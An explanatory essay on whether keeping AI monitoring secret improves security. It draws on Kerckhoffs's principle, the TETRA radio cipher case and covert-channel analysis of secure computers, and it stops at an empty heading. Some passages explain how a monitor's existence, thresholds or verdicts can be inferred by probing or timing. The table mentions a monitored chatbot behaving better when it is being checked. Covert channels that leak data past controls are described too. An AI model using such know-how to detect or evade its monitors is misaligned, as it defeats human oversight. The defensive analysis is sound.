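# Do Hidden Monitoring Channels Make AI Systems More Secure?

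## What can be hidden, from whom, and what Kerckhoffs's principle asks

A monitoring channel is any path by which someone checks or records an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity. It can be a classifier (a model that sorts texts, images or whole conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless), a log, a watermark, a test, or a person who reads transcripts. Companies that run AI systems often keep part of their monitoring secret. Some never mention a check, while others announce it but do not explain how it works or do not tell users when it is triggered. They do this because people who do not know about a check cannot easily plan around it. Security engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for relying too heavily on this secrecy, so that an adversary's ignorance of how a system works becomes a main protection. An adversary is anyone or anything that gains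 by learning about the monitoring or defeating it, such as a customer with bad intentions or the monitored model itself. Whether concealment stops a determined adversary or lasts only until someone looks closely depends a good deal on what the operator hides and from whom.

### Five things an operator can hide

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot. One classifier scores each customer's message before it reaches the chatbot, and a second checks the answer as the chatbot generates it. The company stores the conversations, and staff read a small random sample of them. The company also adds a faint statistical watermark to the answers so that it can recognise its own text later. It could conceal five things about this arrangement.

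| What the company hides | In the chatbot service | Whom it wants to keep in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That a second classifier reads the answers at all | A misusing customer, who would look for a way round it; the chatbot itself, which might behave better during a check |
| Design | The classifier's training data, categories and thresholds | A misusing customer, who would rehearse against a copy; a rival, who would build the same thing for less |
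| Key | The secret number behind the watermark, or the seed of the random draw | Anyone who wants to strip or forge the watermark, or to slip between the draws |
| Verdicts | Whether the classifier flagged this particular message | A misusing customer, who would reword until the flag went away; a network eavesdropper, who wants to know which users raise forbidden subjects |
| Log contents | The stored conversations and the reviewers' notes | A thief after private conversations; an insider who wonders whether the log has caught him |

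A key here is a short secret that its owner can easily change if it leaks. A verdict is the monitor's conclusion about one input, output or conversation.

These adversaries have access to different information. The customer can send as many messages as his account allows and compare the replies. An eavesdropper on the network sees encrypted traffic and little else. An engineer at the company can read the design document, which may include a threshold that the eavesdropper cannot see. If he leaves for a rival, he takes what he remembers with him. The chatbot receives whatever text the company gives it.

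A system can leak information even when nobody is careless. A side channel is information that a system gives away unintentionally, through timing, size, power use or similar traces. If the chatbot stops half a second sooner whenever the classifier flags a reply, a customer can detect the flag by timing the responses. By contrast, NIST's glossary entry *covert channel* restricts that term to an unintended or unauthorised path inside a system that lets two cooperating entities pass information against the security policy, without either exceeding its access rights. Evaluators of secure computers in the United States came to measure such leaks in bits per second.

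### The enemy knows the system

The rule for telling good secrets from bad ones comes from military telegraphy. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. He granted that ingenious schemes can serve a few people who exchange letters for a short while, but army commanders correspond indefinitely and cannot change their conventions whenever they please. His second requirement was therefore that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without harm. His third was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

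Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines, and explicitly excluded the key. He wrote that if too many people hold a system that depends on secrecy, it could be lost in any engagement they fight, even if no clerk takes bribes. He thought this alone was reason to condemn the codebook the French army was then using. He also applied the rule to a cipher he admired, the Austrian colonel Fleissner's improved grille. A grille is a plate with holes that the writer lays over a sheet and turns as he fills in the letters. Kerckhoffs thought Fleissner's version looked unbreakable, but still ruled it out for war because it depended on secrecy. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

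Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, restated Kerckhoffs's principle in what engineers now call Shannon's maxim. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He did so to keep the mathematics tractable, then defended the assumption against the objection that real codebreakers often do not know what system they face.

Part of Shannon's defence was that the enemy's ignorance of the system amounts to a small addition to the key. If the enemy cannot tell whether a message went through a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher, he can treat that choice as the first part of the key and give each option a probability. Hiding the choice then at most triples the number of possibilities, while a random substitution alphabet alone offers 26!, or about 4 × 10^26. An entirely new system would be harder to guess,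 but its inventor must still expect the enemy to learn of it eventually. Shannon called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic".

He also worked out how fast a secret wears away through use. Each intercepted letter rules out some keys, and after roughly

N ≈ H(K) / D

letters only one solution is left. H(K) measures the size of the key space (the logarithm of the number of keys, if all are equally likely) and D is the redundancy of the language per letter, the degree to which its letters are predictable. For simple substitution in English Shannon put N at about 30. Finding that one solution may still take a great deal of labour, which he treated as a separate problem. A monitor's visible reactions play much the same part as intercepted letters: every refusal tells the customer something about the rule behind it. A new key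 starts the count again.

Shannon's theory does not cover the first row of the table. He set aside invisible ink and other methods of hiding a message's existence as "primarily a psychological problem". His theory therefore gives an operator no formula for how long a monitor's existence can be expected to stay secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets, although people often reduce it to a rule against keeping any. The security researcher Steve Bellovin, in a comment reprinted in the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret". The principle concerns what designers should assume, so a company may leave its design unpublished and still comply, provided that publication would do no damage. Petitcolas (2023), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes the second and third requirements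 together to mean that any secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English reprint, remark that readers often forget the clause about replacing the key.

A key is also a secret, and hiding one is necessarily a form of security by obscurity, according to a column in *Communications of the ACM*. The column also describes a monitoring scheme that failed because secure keys did not protect the rest of the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Escrowed Encryption Standard, known as Clipper, a US government encryption design that let law-enforcement agencies listen in. His method let users evade this monitoring without needing keys, a backdoor or a weakness in the encryption algorithm.

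### Which secrets a machine-learning defence may keep

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, brought the principle into machine learning. They were writing for researchers who defend models against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to force a wrong output, often by changing an ordinary image very slightly. Researchers should assume, they argue, that the attacker knows the whole defence, even if all he can do is send inputs and read outputs. The defender may hold back a small amount of information, and has to justify it. Such a secret should generally meet two conditions:

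1. It must be easily replaceable, so that the defender has an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak.
2. It must not be extractable. Someone who queries the system should learn nothing about the secret from the answers.

Their example of a good secret is randomness that the system draws afresh for each input. The attacker may know the distribution of the draws, but not the next draw. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector *r* that the defender adds to every output. An attacker who sees *y = f(x) + r* and knows what the model *f* should have returned can compute *r = y − f(x)*, and one query can be enough to do this.

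Gradient masking is a subtler case. A model's gradients show an attacker which small change to an input would move the output most, and some defences distort or hide them. The defence then looks strong because standard attacks fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can find them by recovering the gradients through ordinary queries or by optimising a different objective. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it, and they call success against such attackers a bare minimum.

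The chatbot company's five secrets differ in how well they meet these conditions. A watermark key or the seed of a random draw can meet both, if the engineers do their work properly. The existence of a check fails the first, because once a newspaper has reported it, the company can build another check but cannot make the old one secret again. The company can replace a classifier's design only by retraining, and every reply the customer sees reveals a little about that design. A single leaked verdict hardly matters, because each message produces a new one, but a customer who can read verdicts at will can use them to learn how to get past the check. Nobody can replace the contents of a log or make a leaked conversation private again, so the log needs strong protection whatever else the company does.

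### The case for hiding, and the case against relying on it

Concealment still has some value. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the old debate to AI, and they first concede that hiding a system does, technically, help to protect it. If a company builds in the best protections it knows and doesn't describe them, an attacker has to work out how the system functions before looking for holes. A perfect system would gain nothing from this, but nobody knows how to build one, so the extra work offers some protection.

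Hall and colleagues object to relying mainly on obscurity, which they call risky at best and a source of false security at worst. An outsider may still find a hidden flaw, and concealment keeps away the people who would have reported it. They point to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, and to the public competitions in which NIST chooses new ciphers, where every candidate needs a fully public description. Companies later put such ciphers into products whose wider design stays secret, so a system can be open in some parts and closed in others.

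Bellovin and Bush (2002) argue in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that hiding vulnerabilities makes them less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Bruce Schneier writes that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied that the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them, and buyers assumed the products were secure. However, Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the flaws that turn up. Security researchers have since built an economic model of the trade-off between helping attackers and helping defenders.

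The analogy with ciphers is weaker for AI in at least two ways, both of which favour concealment. First, when a measure becomes a target, people game it and it stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). For example, a customer who knows the cut-off for a classifier's score can aim just below it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful because its details are public. They still lean towards disclosing metrics, since an outside analysis without them would be seriously incomplete. Second, AI vulnerabilities may be harder to fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security for this reason. Publishing a weakness does less good when it won't be patched soon.

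The risk of gaming is probably the best argument for hiding a monitor's design. This argument holds only while customers cannot estimate the cut-off by sending messages and watching what happens, which is Carlini's second condition.

### Two tests

The value of concealing a fact depends on two things. The first is how much protection remains once the adversary learns it. Suppose the chatbot company's staff read one conversation in a hundred, at random. A customer who learns this still can't tell which of his conversations they will read, so most of the protection remains. If the company instead relied on a fixed list of forbidden words, a customer who had the list could avoid those words, and no protection would remain.

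The other question is how hard the secret is to recover compared with how hard it is to replace. Recovering it means learning it by any route, whether observation, extraction through queries, inference or a leak. Suppose a customer can map a classifier's threshold with a few hundred dollars' worth of messages, while the company needs a month to train a new classifier. The customer can do this again after every release, and the company falls further behind each time. By contrast, a well-made key may be too expensive for anyone to find, and changing it takes moments.

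Time matters to both answers, and Kerckhoffs argued about it with officers of his day. They held that orders in war need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break would do, especially as correspondents could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays valuable for more than a day, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. He agreed that being able to change keys was essential, but considered it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the mishaps of a long campaign. The officers' reasoning does hold when the protected information expires quickly, as with a test that an operator runs once and then discards. Otherwise, replacing a secret also requires noticing that it has leaked and getting the new one to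 everybody who uses it.

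## TETRA: radio ciphers kept secret for over two decades

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for two-way radio. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in 1995, and most of the world's police forces now use it, as do armed forces, ports, airports and railways. Some power companies and pipeline operators send control commands over it. Midnight Blue, the Dutch security firm that reverse-engineered the system, says more than 100 countries have TETRA networks. ETSI kept the design of its ciphers secret for more than twenty years. Outsiders have since recovered most of them, so we can compare what the secrecy protected with what it concealed.

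### A public standard with secret ciphers

ETSI published most of the standard, so anyone could read how a radio joins a network or formats a message. It withheld the cryptography, which consists of a suite for authentication and key distribution (TAA1) and four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, that encrypt radio traffic. All four take an 80-bit key.

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes the terms on which a company could see the TETRA ciphers. ETSI gave the specifications only to manufacturers it accepted as bona fide, and it kept a register of those manufacturers. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and build in protections against reverse engineering, which means working out a design from the finished product. For the TEA2 cipher, even firms that installed, repaired or destroyed radios needed a licence.

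| Cipher | Intended users | What Midnight Blue found |
|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | General use, worldwide | The cipher cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European emergency services | No serious weakness |
| TEA3 | Emergency services outside Europe | An odd component, but no practical attack |
| TEA4 | General use, though hardly anyone adopted it | Not examined |

### Getting the ciphers out of a radio

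Midnight Blue's three researchers began work in January 2021 with a grant from the NLnet Foundation. They chose to study the Motorola MTM5400, an ordinary commercial radio. Its firmware (the software built into the device) contained an encrypted block that the radio decrypts only inside a protected area of its chip. Nearby error messages suggested that this block contained the ciphers.

A bug in the radio's modem interface let the researchers run their own code on the main processor. The chip had memory protection that could have stopped them from reaching its second processor, but nobody had configured it. They couldn't read the protected area itself, but they could have it decrypt data of their choosing and measure how long that took. Clearing part of the chip's fast memory beforehand made some table lookups slower than others, and the average delay over thousands of attempts revealed 48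 of the 128 bits of the key that encrypted the block. A longer version of the attack recovered the rest. ETSI's secret therefore came out partly through a side channel. The researchers found firmware containing TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 online and extracted all three.

On 14 December 2021 they contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre with their findings. It had taken them less than a year.

### An 80-bit key worth 32 bits

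TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key into a 32-bit register. Everything the cipher does afterwards depends only on that register and the network time, which is public. An eavesdropper therefore has to try 2^32 keys, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2^80. Meijer and colleagues tried all of them in about 52 seconds on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. At that speed, trying 2^80 keys would take roughly 460 million years.

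An eavesdropper can easily recognise the right key, because base stations repeat certain messages and only the right key decrypts the repeats to identical text. With short keys from three different channels, he can find the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network, after about seven more minutes of searching. He only needs to listen, so he leaves no trace, and he can decrypt recordings from years ago. He can also encrypt forged messages.

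Meijer and colleagues call the weakening of TEA1 obviously deliberate. Repairing it would break compatibility, so an operator who wants a better cipher has to update or replace every radio on the network, with no secure transition period. Midnight Blue advises users to treat TEA1 traffic as unencrypted.

The researchers extracted TEA2 from the same radios in the same project and found nothing seriously wrong with it. As Kerckhoffs's principle would predict, TEA2's users lost little security when the design became public, while TEA1's users lost nearly all of theirs.

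Another critical flaw was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. A TETRA radio combines its key with the network time to produce a keystream, the string of bits that it mixes into a message to hide it. The time is different for each message, so no keystream should repeat. But base stations broadcast the time without authenticating it. An attacker who overpowers the station's signal can set a radio's clock back to the time of a message he has recorded, which makes the radio produce the same keystream. He can then work out the keystream bit by bit by sending guesses to the radio, which acknowledges a message only if the guess was right. The attack works on all the ciphers, including TEA2.

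Anyone could have spotted this in the public documents. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers put researchers off TETRA, which would mean that concealing one part of the system also hid mistakes in the open part. Equipment was another obstacle. Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer (2023) report in their conference slides, *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, that ETSI called the attack theoretical, but that neither ETSI nor the other organisations they asked would supply a base station for a test. The team bought an old Motorola base station, added the missing cipher to its firmware and carried out the attack on it.

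### ETSI's defence and its change of course

Midnight Blue and the Dutch authorities circulated a detailed advisory in February 2022. The firm announced the flaws publicly on 24 July 2023 and released the technical details on 9 August. It held back one algorithm, which hides radios' identities, until December at the request of some of the parties.

In its reply of 24 July, ETSI (2023) maintained that the research had affirmed TETRA's overall strength and said it knew of no attacks on working networks. It explained that export controls had determined how strong the encryption could be, and said it did not consider the result a "backdoor". Bruce Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (2023), answered that ETSI had just given the definition of a backdoor. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a later analysis by other cryptographers, calls the label debatable and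 points to parallels between TEA1 and two other ciphers, TEA4 and TEA7. TEA7 is one of three ciphers that ETSI introduced in 2022 to supplement the old set.

The people who relied on the radios could not see the weakness. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Kim Zetter that nobody could have exported TEA1 with the full strength of an 80-bit key. Manufacturers knew the key's real strength but the public did not, and an ETSI spokeswoman added that vendors could have told customers how to protect themselves. Zetter objected that ETSI could have kept the algorithm private and still disclosed how strong the key was. This seems right, because export rules may explain the short key but not why buyers had to believe it was longer.

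Murgatroyd thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Wetzels and colleagues responded by running the attack on a 1998 Toshiba laptop with 32 megabytes of memory. Murgatroyd also told Zetter that the new ciphers were secret because governments had strongly recommended it, although ETSI could choose to publish them. When she said that TETRA owed its reputation to obscurity, he replied that obscurity was "also a way of maintaining security".

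ETSI changed its position within months. Zero Day's *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* reported that the committee would probably vote on 26 October if its members could not agree informally. The members reached full consensus that month to publish all seven ciphers and both versions of the authentication suite. ETSI (2023) announced the decision on 14 November, explaining that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s but that public ciphers such as AES now protect government networks. It added that open scrutiny allows people to find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

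ETSI had recommended end-to-end encryption as the remedy for TEA1, but this layer was still secret. It is an optional and expensive extra that encrypts a call all the way from one radio to the other. Meijer and colleagues had also thought it would probably help, but warned that they could not vouch for products that outsiders had hardly any chance to inspect. They then spent about a year studying one of these products and presented the results in August 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025), they found that the product reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and that attackers could replay old traffic or inject voice into a call. They also found that the fix for one of the 2023 flaws was insufficient.

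A 56-bit key is much harder to guess than a 32-bit one. If each guess took as long as it does for TEA1, a single GTX 1080 would need about 28 years to try every key, though a thousand of them would need only ten days. The press report *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* says the short key probably affects only some users of the scheme, but it could not establish who they were or whether they knew about it. The buyers of this layer are typically special forces and intelligence teams, who bought it because they did not want to rely on the ordinary ciphers.

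### What the secrecy achieved

Nobody published a break of TETRA's ciphers for more than two decades, which Murgatroyd thought was not a bad record. Ordinary criminals probably could not listen in during most of that time, and much of what police officers say on the radio is useless by the next day. Keeping the ciphers secret may have worked well enough to protect such short-lived messages from ordinary criminals.

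The record shows little about better-equipped adversaries, because listening to TEA1 traffic leaves nothing for the network's owner to find. There are several signs that others knew of the weakness. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) notes that a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 described the encryption in TETRA equipment for Iran as "less than 40-bits". After extracting the ciphers, Midnight Blue learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source and had found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. Wetzels and colleagues also cite documents leaked by Edward Snowden that show American and Australian agencies setting out to collect Indonesian police traffic on TETRA during the 2007 climate conference in Bali. They acknowledge in their slides that the documents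 do not prove that anyone used the short key, but intelligence agencies were clearly interested in these networks.

In the five years before the disclosure, Poland, Bulgaria and Croatia all bought TEA1 equipment for police or military use, although ETSI's rules had long allowed them to use TEA2. Murgatroyd had said he would expect anyone in Europe with high security needs to use TEA2. ETSI's secrecy made it harder for these buyers to see why they should choose it.

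Keeping the ciphers secret seems to have worked against people with little money or skill, but its protection against states was doubtful. It also deprived users of information they needed. It is unclear how far these findings generalise, since TETRA is a single case and nobody can observe what would have happened if ETSI had published the ciphers in 1995.

### Why closed systems may attract the wrong people

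Security researchers, including Bellovin and Bush (2002), have long argued that secrecy leaves flaws in place for malicious people to find first, but they have argued mostly from experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) use game theory to ask whether this general claim follows from how rational hackers would behave.

Their model has well-meaning hackers, who report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and malicious ones, who exploit or sell it. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, or none. Examining an open system costs nothing, while examining a closed one costs something, whether in labour, equipment or legal risk. The first to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. If *n* hackers examine the same system, hacker *i* wins with probability

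p_i = w(s_i) / [w(s_1) + … + w(s_n)]

where s_i is his skill and *w* is a function that increases with skill. Both kinds of hacker have the same range of skills. They differ in what they expect to gain, because a flaw is usually worth more to someone who sells it than to someone who reports it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten well-meaning and ten malicious hackers, all equally skilled, choose between one open and one closed system. Being first to find a flaw is worth 10 to a well-meaning hacker and 100 to a malicious one, and examining the closed system costs 20. The well-meaning hackers all choose the open system, because examining the closed one costs more than they could gain. Seven malicious hackers join them, and the other three examine the closed system, where each can expect a net gain of about 13. A fourth would expect only 5 there, less than the 6 or so he can expect from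 the open system, so he doesn't switch. A well-meaning hacker therefore has a 10/17 (59 per cent) chance of being first to find the flaw in the open system, and no chance in the closed one.

The barrier to entry drives away the people the owner would have wanted, which economists call adverse selection. Park and Park prove that this happens in every equilibrium (a state in which no hacker would do better by changing his choice), provided that enough hackers take part. Under that condition, any open system is more likely than any closed one to have its flaw found first by a well-meaning hacker, and less likely to have it found first by a malicious one.

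The number of hackers matters because secrecy could in principle deter all of them. For two hackers, Park and Park prove their result only for cases in which somebody finds the flaw. But if an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below one per cent. A police radio standard used in more than 100 countries surely attracts that many. An obscure internal tool at a small company might not, so hiding its design could be sensible.

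The theorem also requires that at least a tiny fraction of well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without spending money or effort, for instance because they come across flaws by accident. If everyone has to spend even a little, the proof no longer applies directly, though Park and Park give reasons for thinking that open systems would still be safer in practice. This assumption is stronger than it looks. For example, testing TETRA's clock flaw required a base station, even though the relevant documents were public.

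The model also rates a system as safer when a well-meaning hacker is the first to find its flaw, on the assumption that a repair will follow. By that measure, Midnight Blue's work made TEA1 safer, but many operators cannot replace the cipher and remain exposed, now to anyone who reads the paper. The model also includes only who finds a flaw first, not how long it takes to find. An owner who expects to retire a system in two years may care more about how long a flaw stays hidden than about who eventually finds it.

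TETRA still fits the theory fairly well. Intelligence agencies had the most to gain from studying the ciphers and could most easily afford to, while Midnight Blue needed a foundation's grant.

### Hiding as a legitimate move

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) disputes the principle that there is no security by obscurity. Shannon imagined an attacker with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two founders of modern cryptography, assumed a realistic amount instead, and much of today's encryption depends on that limit. Pavlovic argues that cryptographers still treat the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will think of any attack program that can exist. A real attacker has to work out how a system functions and invent a way to break it, and Pavlovic sees no reason why defenders shouldn't exploit that difficulty.

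Pavlovic therefore treats security as a game of incomplete information, in which neither player knows enough to predict the other. The usual definitions let an attacker probe the system as much as he likes but do not let the system study him. Pavlovic would let the defender learn too. A defender has to guard every entrance, but an attacker who gets inside has to hide every trace of himself, because the defender needs to recognise only one. Pavlovic also proposes "one-way programming", meaning programs that are easy to write and run but very hard to understand from outside, much as some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

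This is a research programme, and Pavlovic himself describes one-way programming as a goal. Without a measure of how hard a design is to work out, its owner can't tell whether the secret will last a week or twenty years. TETRA is also a poor candidate for the approach. Every radio contained the finished cipher, so the researchers only had to extract and read it, and the design could not adapt to anything they did. Pavlovic's case is stronger for a defender who can watch the attacker and change in response.

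### From a radio to a server

The operator of a secret AI monitor is often in that position. TETRA's ciphers sat in millions of radios that their owners could take apart, and a network stays exposed until its last old radio is out of use. A classifier on a company's server stays there unless somebody steals it or the company puts it on customers' phones, as Apple did with its NeuralHash scanner. If the company finds a weakness, it can retrain the classifier and every customer gets the new version at once. Customers who probe the classifier also have to send messages that the company can record and study, whereas people could listen to TEA1 traffic without giving the police anything to study.

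The selection effect and the problem of the uninformed buyer both carry over to AI monitoring. If a company's terms of service forbid outsiders to test its classifier, an academic with a reputation to lose is more likely to obey than a customer who already means to break the terms. A hospital or ministry buying a secret monitor can't tell whether the monitor catches nine attacks in ten or one in ten, and may choose the weaker product, as Poland did with its TETRA radios.

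Retraining also helps little if nobody notices that the classifier needs it. The company can study the probes only if it recognises them among millions of ordinary messages, and a customer who has found a gap has good reason to use it sparingly. Even quickly replacing a broken cipher or classifier protects only later messages. An eavesdropper who recorded TEA1 traffic ten years ago can decrypt it today, whatever cipher the network has since adopted, and a company can't take back harmful instructions that its old classifier let through.

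## Covert channels: how US evaluators measured leaks from secure computers

Midnight Blue recovered a TETRA radio's key partly by timing the chip that held it. By then, computer scientists had been studying unintended leaks for almost fifty years. Working on computers that handled military secrets, they learned to estimate how fast a secret could leak, in bits per second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). An operator with a hidden monitor can use the same methods to estimate how long the monitor will stay hidden.

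### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data, such as a program that calculates his tax. If the program gets the sums wrong, he can use the wrong answers as evidence to demand his money back. But if it does the sums correctly and also passes his income to the person who wrote it, he will generally have no sign of the leak. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the customer.

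An operating system can stop the program from sending its owner a message or writing to a file he can read. Lampson was more interested in subtler leaks. For example, the owner has to see the bill for the program's services, and the program can encode data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

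Another of his examples uses file locks. Many systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another program has it open. The tax program can open a file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the same file, and an error means 1. The file can be empty. Two more files serve as clocks, which the programs use to signal that a bit has been sent or received. This is a storage channel, because one program changes something that the system stores and another detects the change.

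In a timing channel, one program affects how long another has to wait. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes two programs that share a processor and agree on a series of moments. At each moment, the sender runs to send a 1 or sleeps to send a 0. The receiver tries to run at the same time and notices whether it can. Other programs on the machine will garble some of the bits, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through as long as the sender has some effect on the system, however small.

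Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for leaks like the second one, but later writers use it for both. The Pentagon was interested because it wanted to process Top Secret and less sensitive material on the same computer. The operating system was supposed to stop information from flowing to a lower level, even if a spy had planted a malicious program at the higher one. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE, a research organisation, about one such system. He had just proved mathematically that the system obeyed the standard security model. Its designer then explained that a high-level program could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota.

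### Listing what programs share

Until the early 1980s, analysts mostly found such channels by ingenuity. In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a more systematic search. The analyst lists every resource that more than one process (a running program) can use, and breaks it down into attributes. A file, for instance, has contents, but it is also locked or unlocked. He then lists the operations that the system offers and marks which attributes each one can modify (M) or reference, meaning read (R). Here are two rows for the small file system that Kemmerer used as an illustration:

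| Attribute | Write to file | Read file | Lock file | Unlock file | Open file | Ask if locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | M | R | | | | |
| Locked or not | R | | R, M | R, M | R | R |

A row with both an M and an R may indicate a covert channel. Suppose two processes are allowed to write to a file but not to read it. They can't exchange messages through its contents, but one process can lock the file or leave it unlocked, and the other can check whether it is locked.

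A storage channel needs four things:

1. Both processes have access to the same attribute.
2. The sender can make it change.
3. The receiver can detect the change.
4. The two have some way to start communicating and keep their steps in order.

An analyst can use the matrix to settle the first three almost mechanically, but Kemmerer warns that the fourth takes imagination and insight into the system. For a timing channel, the receiver also needs a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver waits.

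Some leaks pass through several attributes. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of who is logged in. A second operation reads only that record, but it may reveal something about a password if the update depends on it. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column, and repeats this until there are no more entries to add. The analyst can then discard channels between processes that are allowed to communicate anyway.

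The result is only as good as the description the analyst starts from. Gligor reports that analysts of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, filled in a matrix for three internal variables from the reference manuals. An automated tool then examined the source code, which showed that the manuals had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Source code is a better basis but takes far more work to analyze. One analysis of Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Automated tools could produce many false alarms. One run on the specification of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, left 68 information flows that analysts could not prove safe, but only 14 of them caused covert channels.

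### How much leakage the Orange Book allowed

The Department of Defense (1985) set the rules for secure computers in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. For a system to qualify for class B2, its developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate at which each one could leak data. Class B3 extended this requirement to timing channels, and class A1 also required formal methods.

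The Orange Book's section on the subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out how much leakage was tolerable:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's rate is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device printed it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits per second (one bit in ten seconds), the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

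The department allowed these leaks because closing them can slow the computer down for everyone. Many slow channels were also built so deeply into the design that removing them would have been very expensive.

The figures are outdated. Millen traces the first to the ASR-33 teletype and notes that some nearly unavoidable hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second. He also points out that a computer's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at 1 bit per second.

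Gligor likewise finds no specific policy that justifies the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and argues that limits should depend on what the computer holds. He imagines a system with up to 10,000 classified satellite images of farmland and a channel that leaks 10,000 bits per second. Leaking one image would take about 200 seconds, so a spy could get at most 18 in an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and an audit would probably catch him if he continued. A second system generates 64-bit keys that each last for an eight-hour session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in less than 11 minutes, and the spy can use it for the rest of the session. Gligor suggests a limit of about 0.002 bits per second for this system, one five-millionth of the rate he would accept for the first.

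It is hard to say how often anyone used these channels. A spy would have to plant one program among the secrets, run another at a lower security level at the same time, and wait for the bits to come out. According to Millen, the question of whether anyone had tried this was so sensitive that it went unanswered for years, until Bob Morris said only "Yes" at a workshop. Millen doesn't describe any cases.

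### Remove, slow down, audit

Gligor's guide, which the National Computer Security Center published for developers and evaluators, describes three ways to deal with a known channel. The first is to remove it, usually by ending the sharing that makes it possible. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* gives the example of a high-level process that fills up a disk, which a low-level process can detect by asking for more space. Giving each level a fixed share of the disk removes the channel but leaves some space unused. Other channels depend on behaviour that users expect. For instance, Unix refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it, so a high-level process can signal to a low-level one by adding a file to a shared directory or removing it. Removing this channel would mean changing Unix, which might break existing programs.

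The second response is to make the channel slower or noisier. Most systems number new processes consecutively, so a receiver can create two processes and tell from the gap in their numbers whether the sender created one in between. This can leak 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random makes the leak negligible and adds almost no overhead. Another technique, "fuzzy time", makes the clock that programs see slightly and randomly wrong. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5 or 6 per cent. Designers can also delay the error message that a program receives when a resource runs out. Ordinary programs rarely see these errors, so the delay mostly affects people using the channel.

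The third response, auditing, is to leave the channel open and record its use. This is meant to deter people from leaking data, so it works only if they know that use is recorded. But an auditor often can't distinguish a signal from ordinary activity, and a spy can encrypt the data before leaking it, so the records won't show what he took. Some timing channels are impractical to audit. Gligor adds that the Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit its channels, and left the owner to decide whether to do so.

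Developers therefore seldom removed every leak. They measured each one and decided how much information loss to accept. Lampson had suggested this in 1973, when he called limiting a channel's capacity a cheaper alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage.

### Working out a channel's capacity

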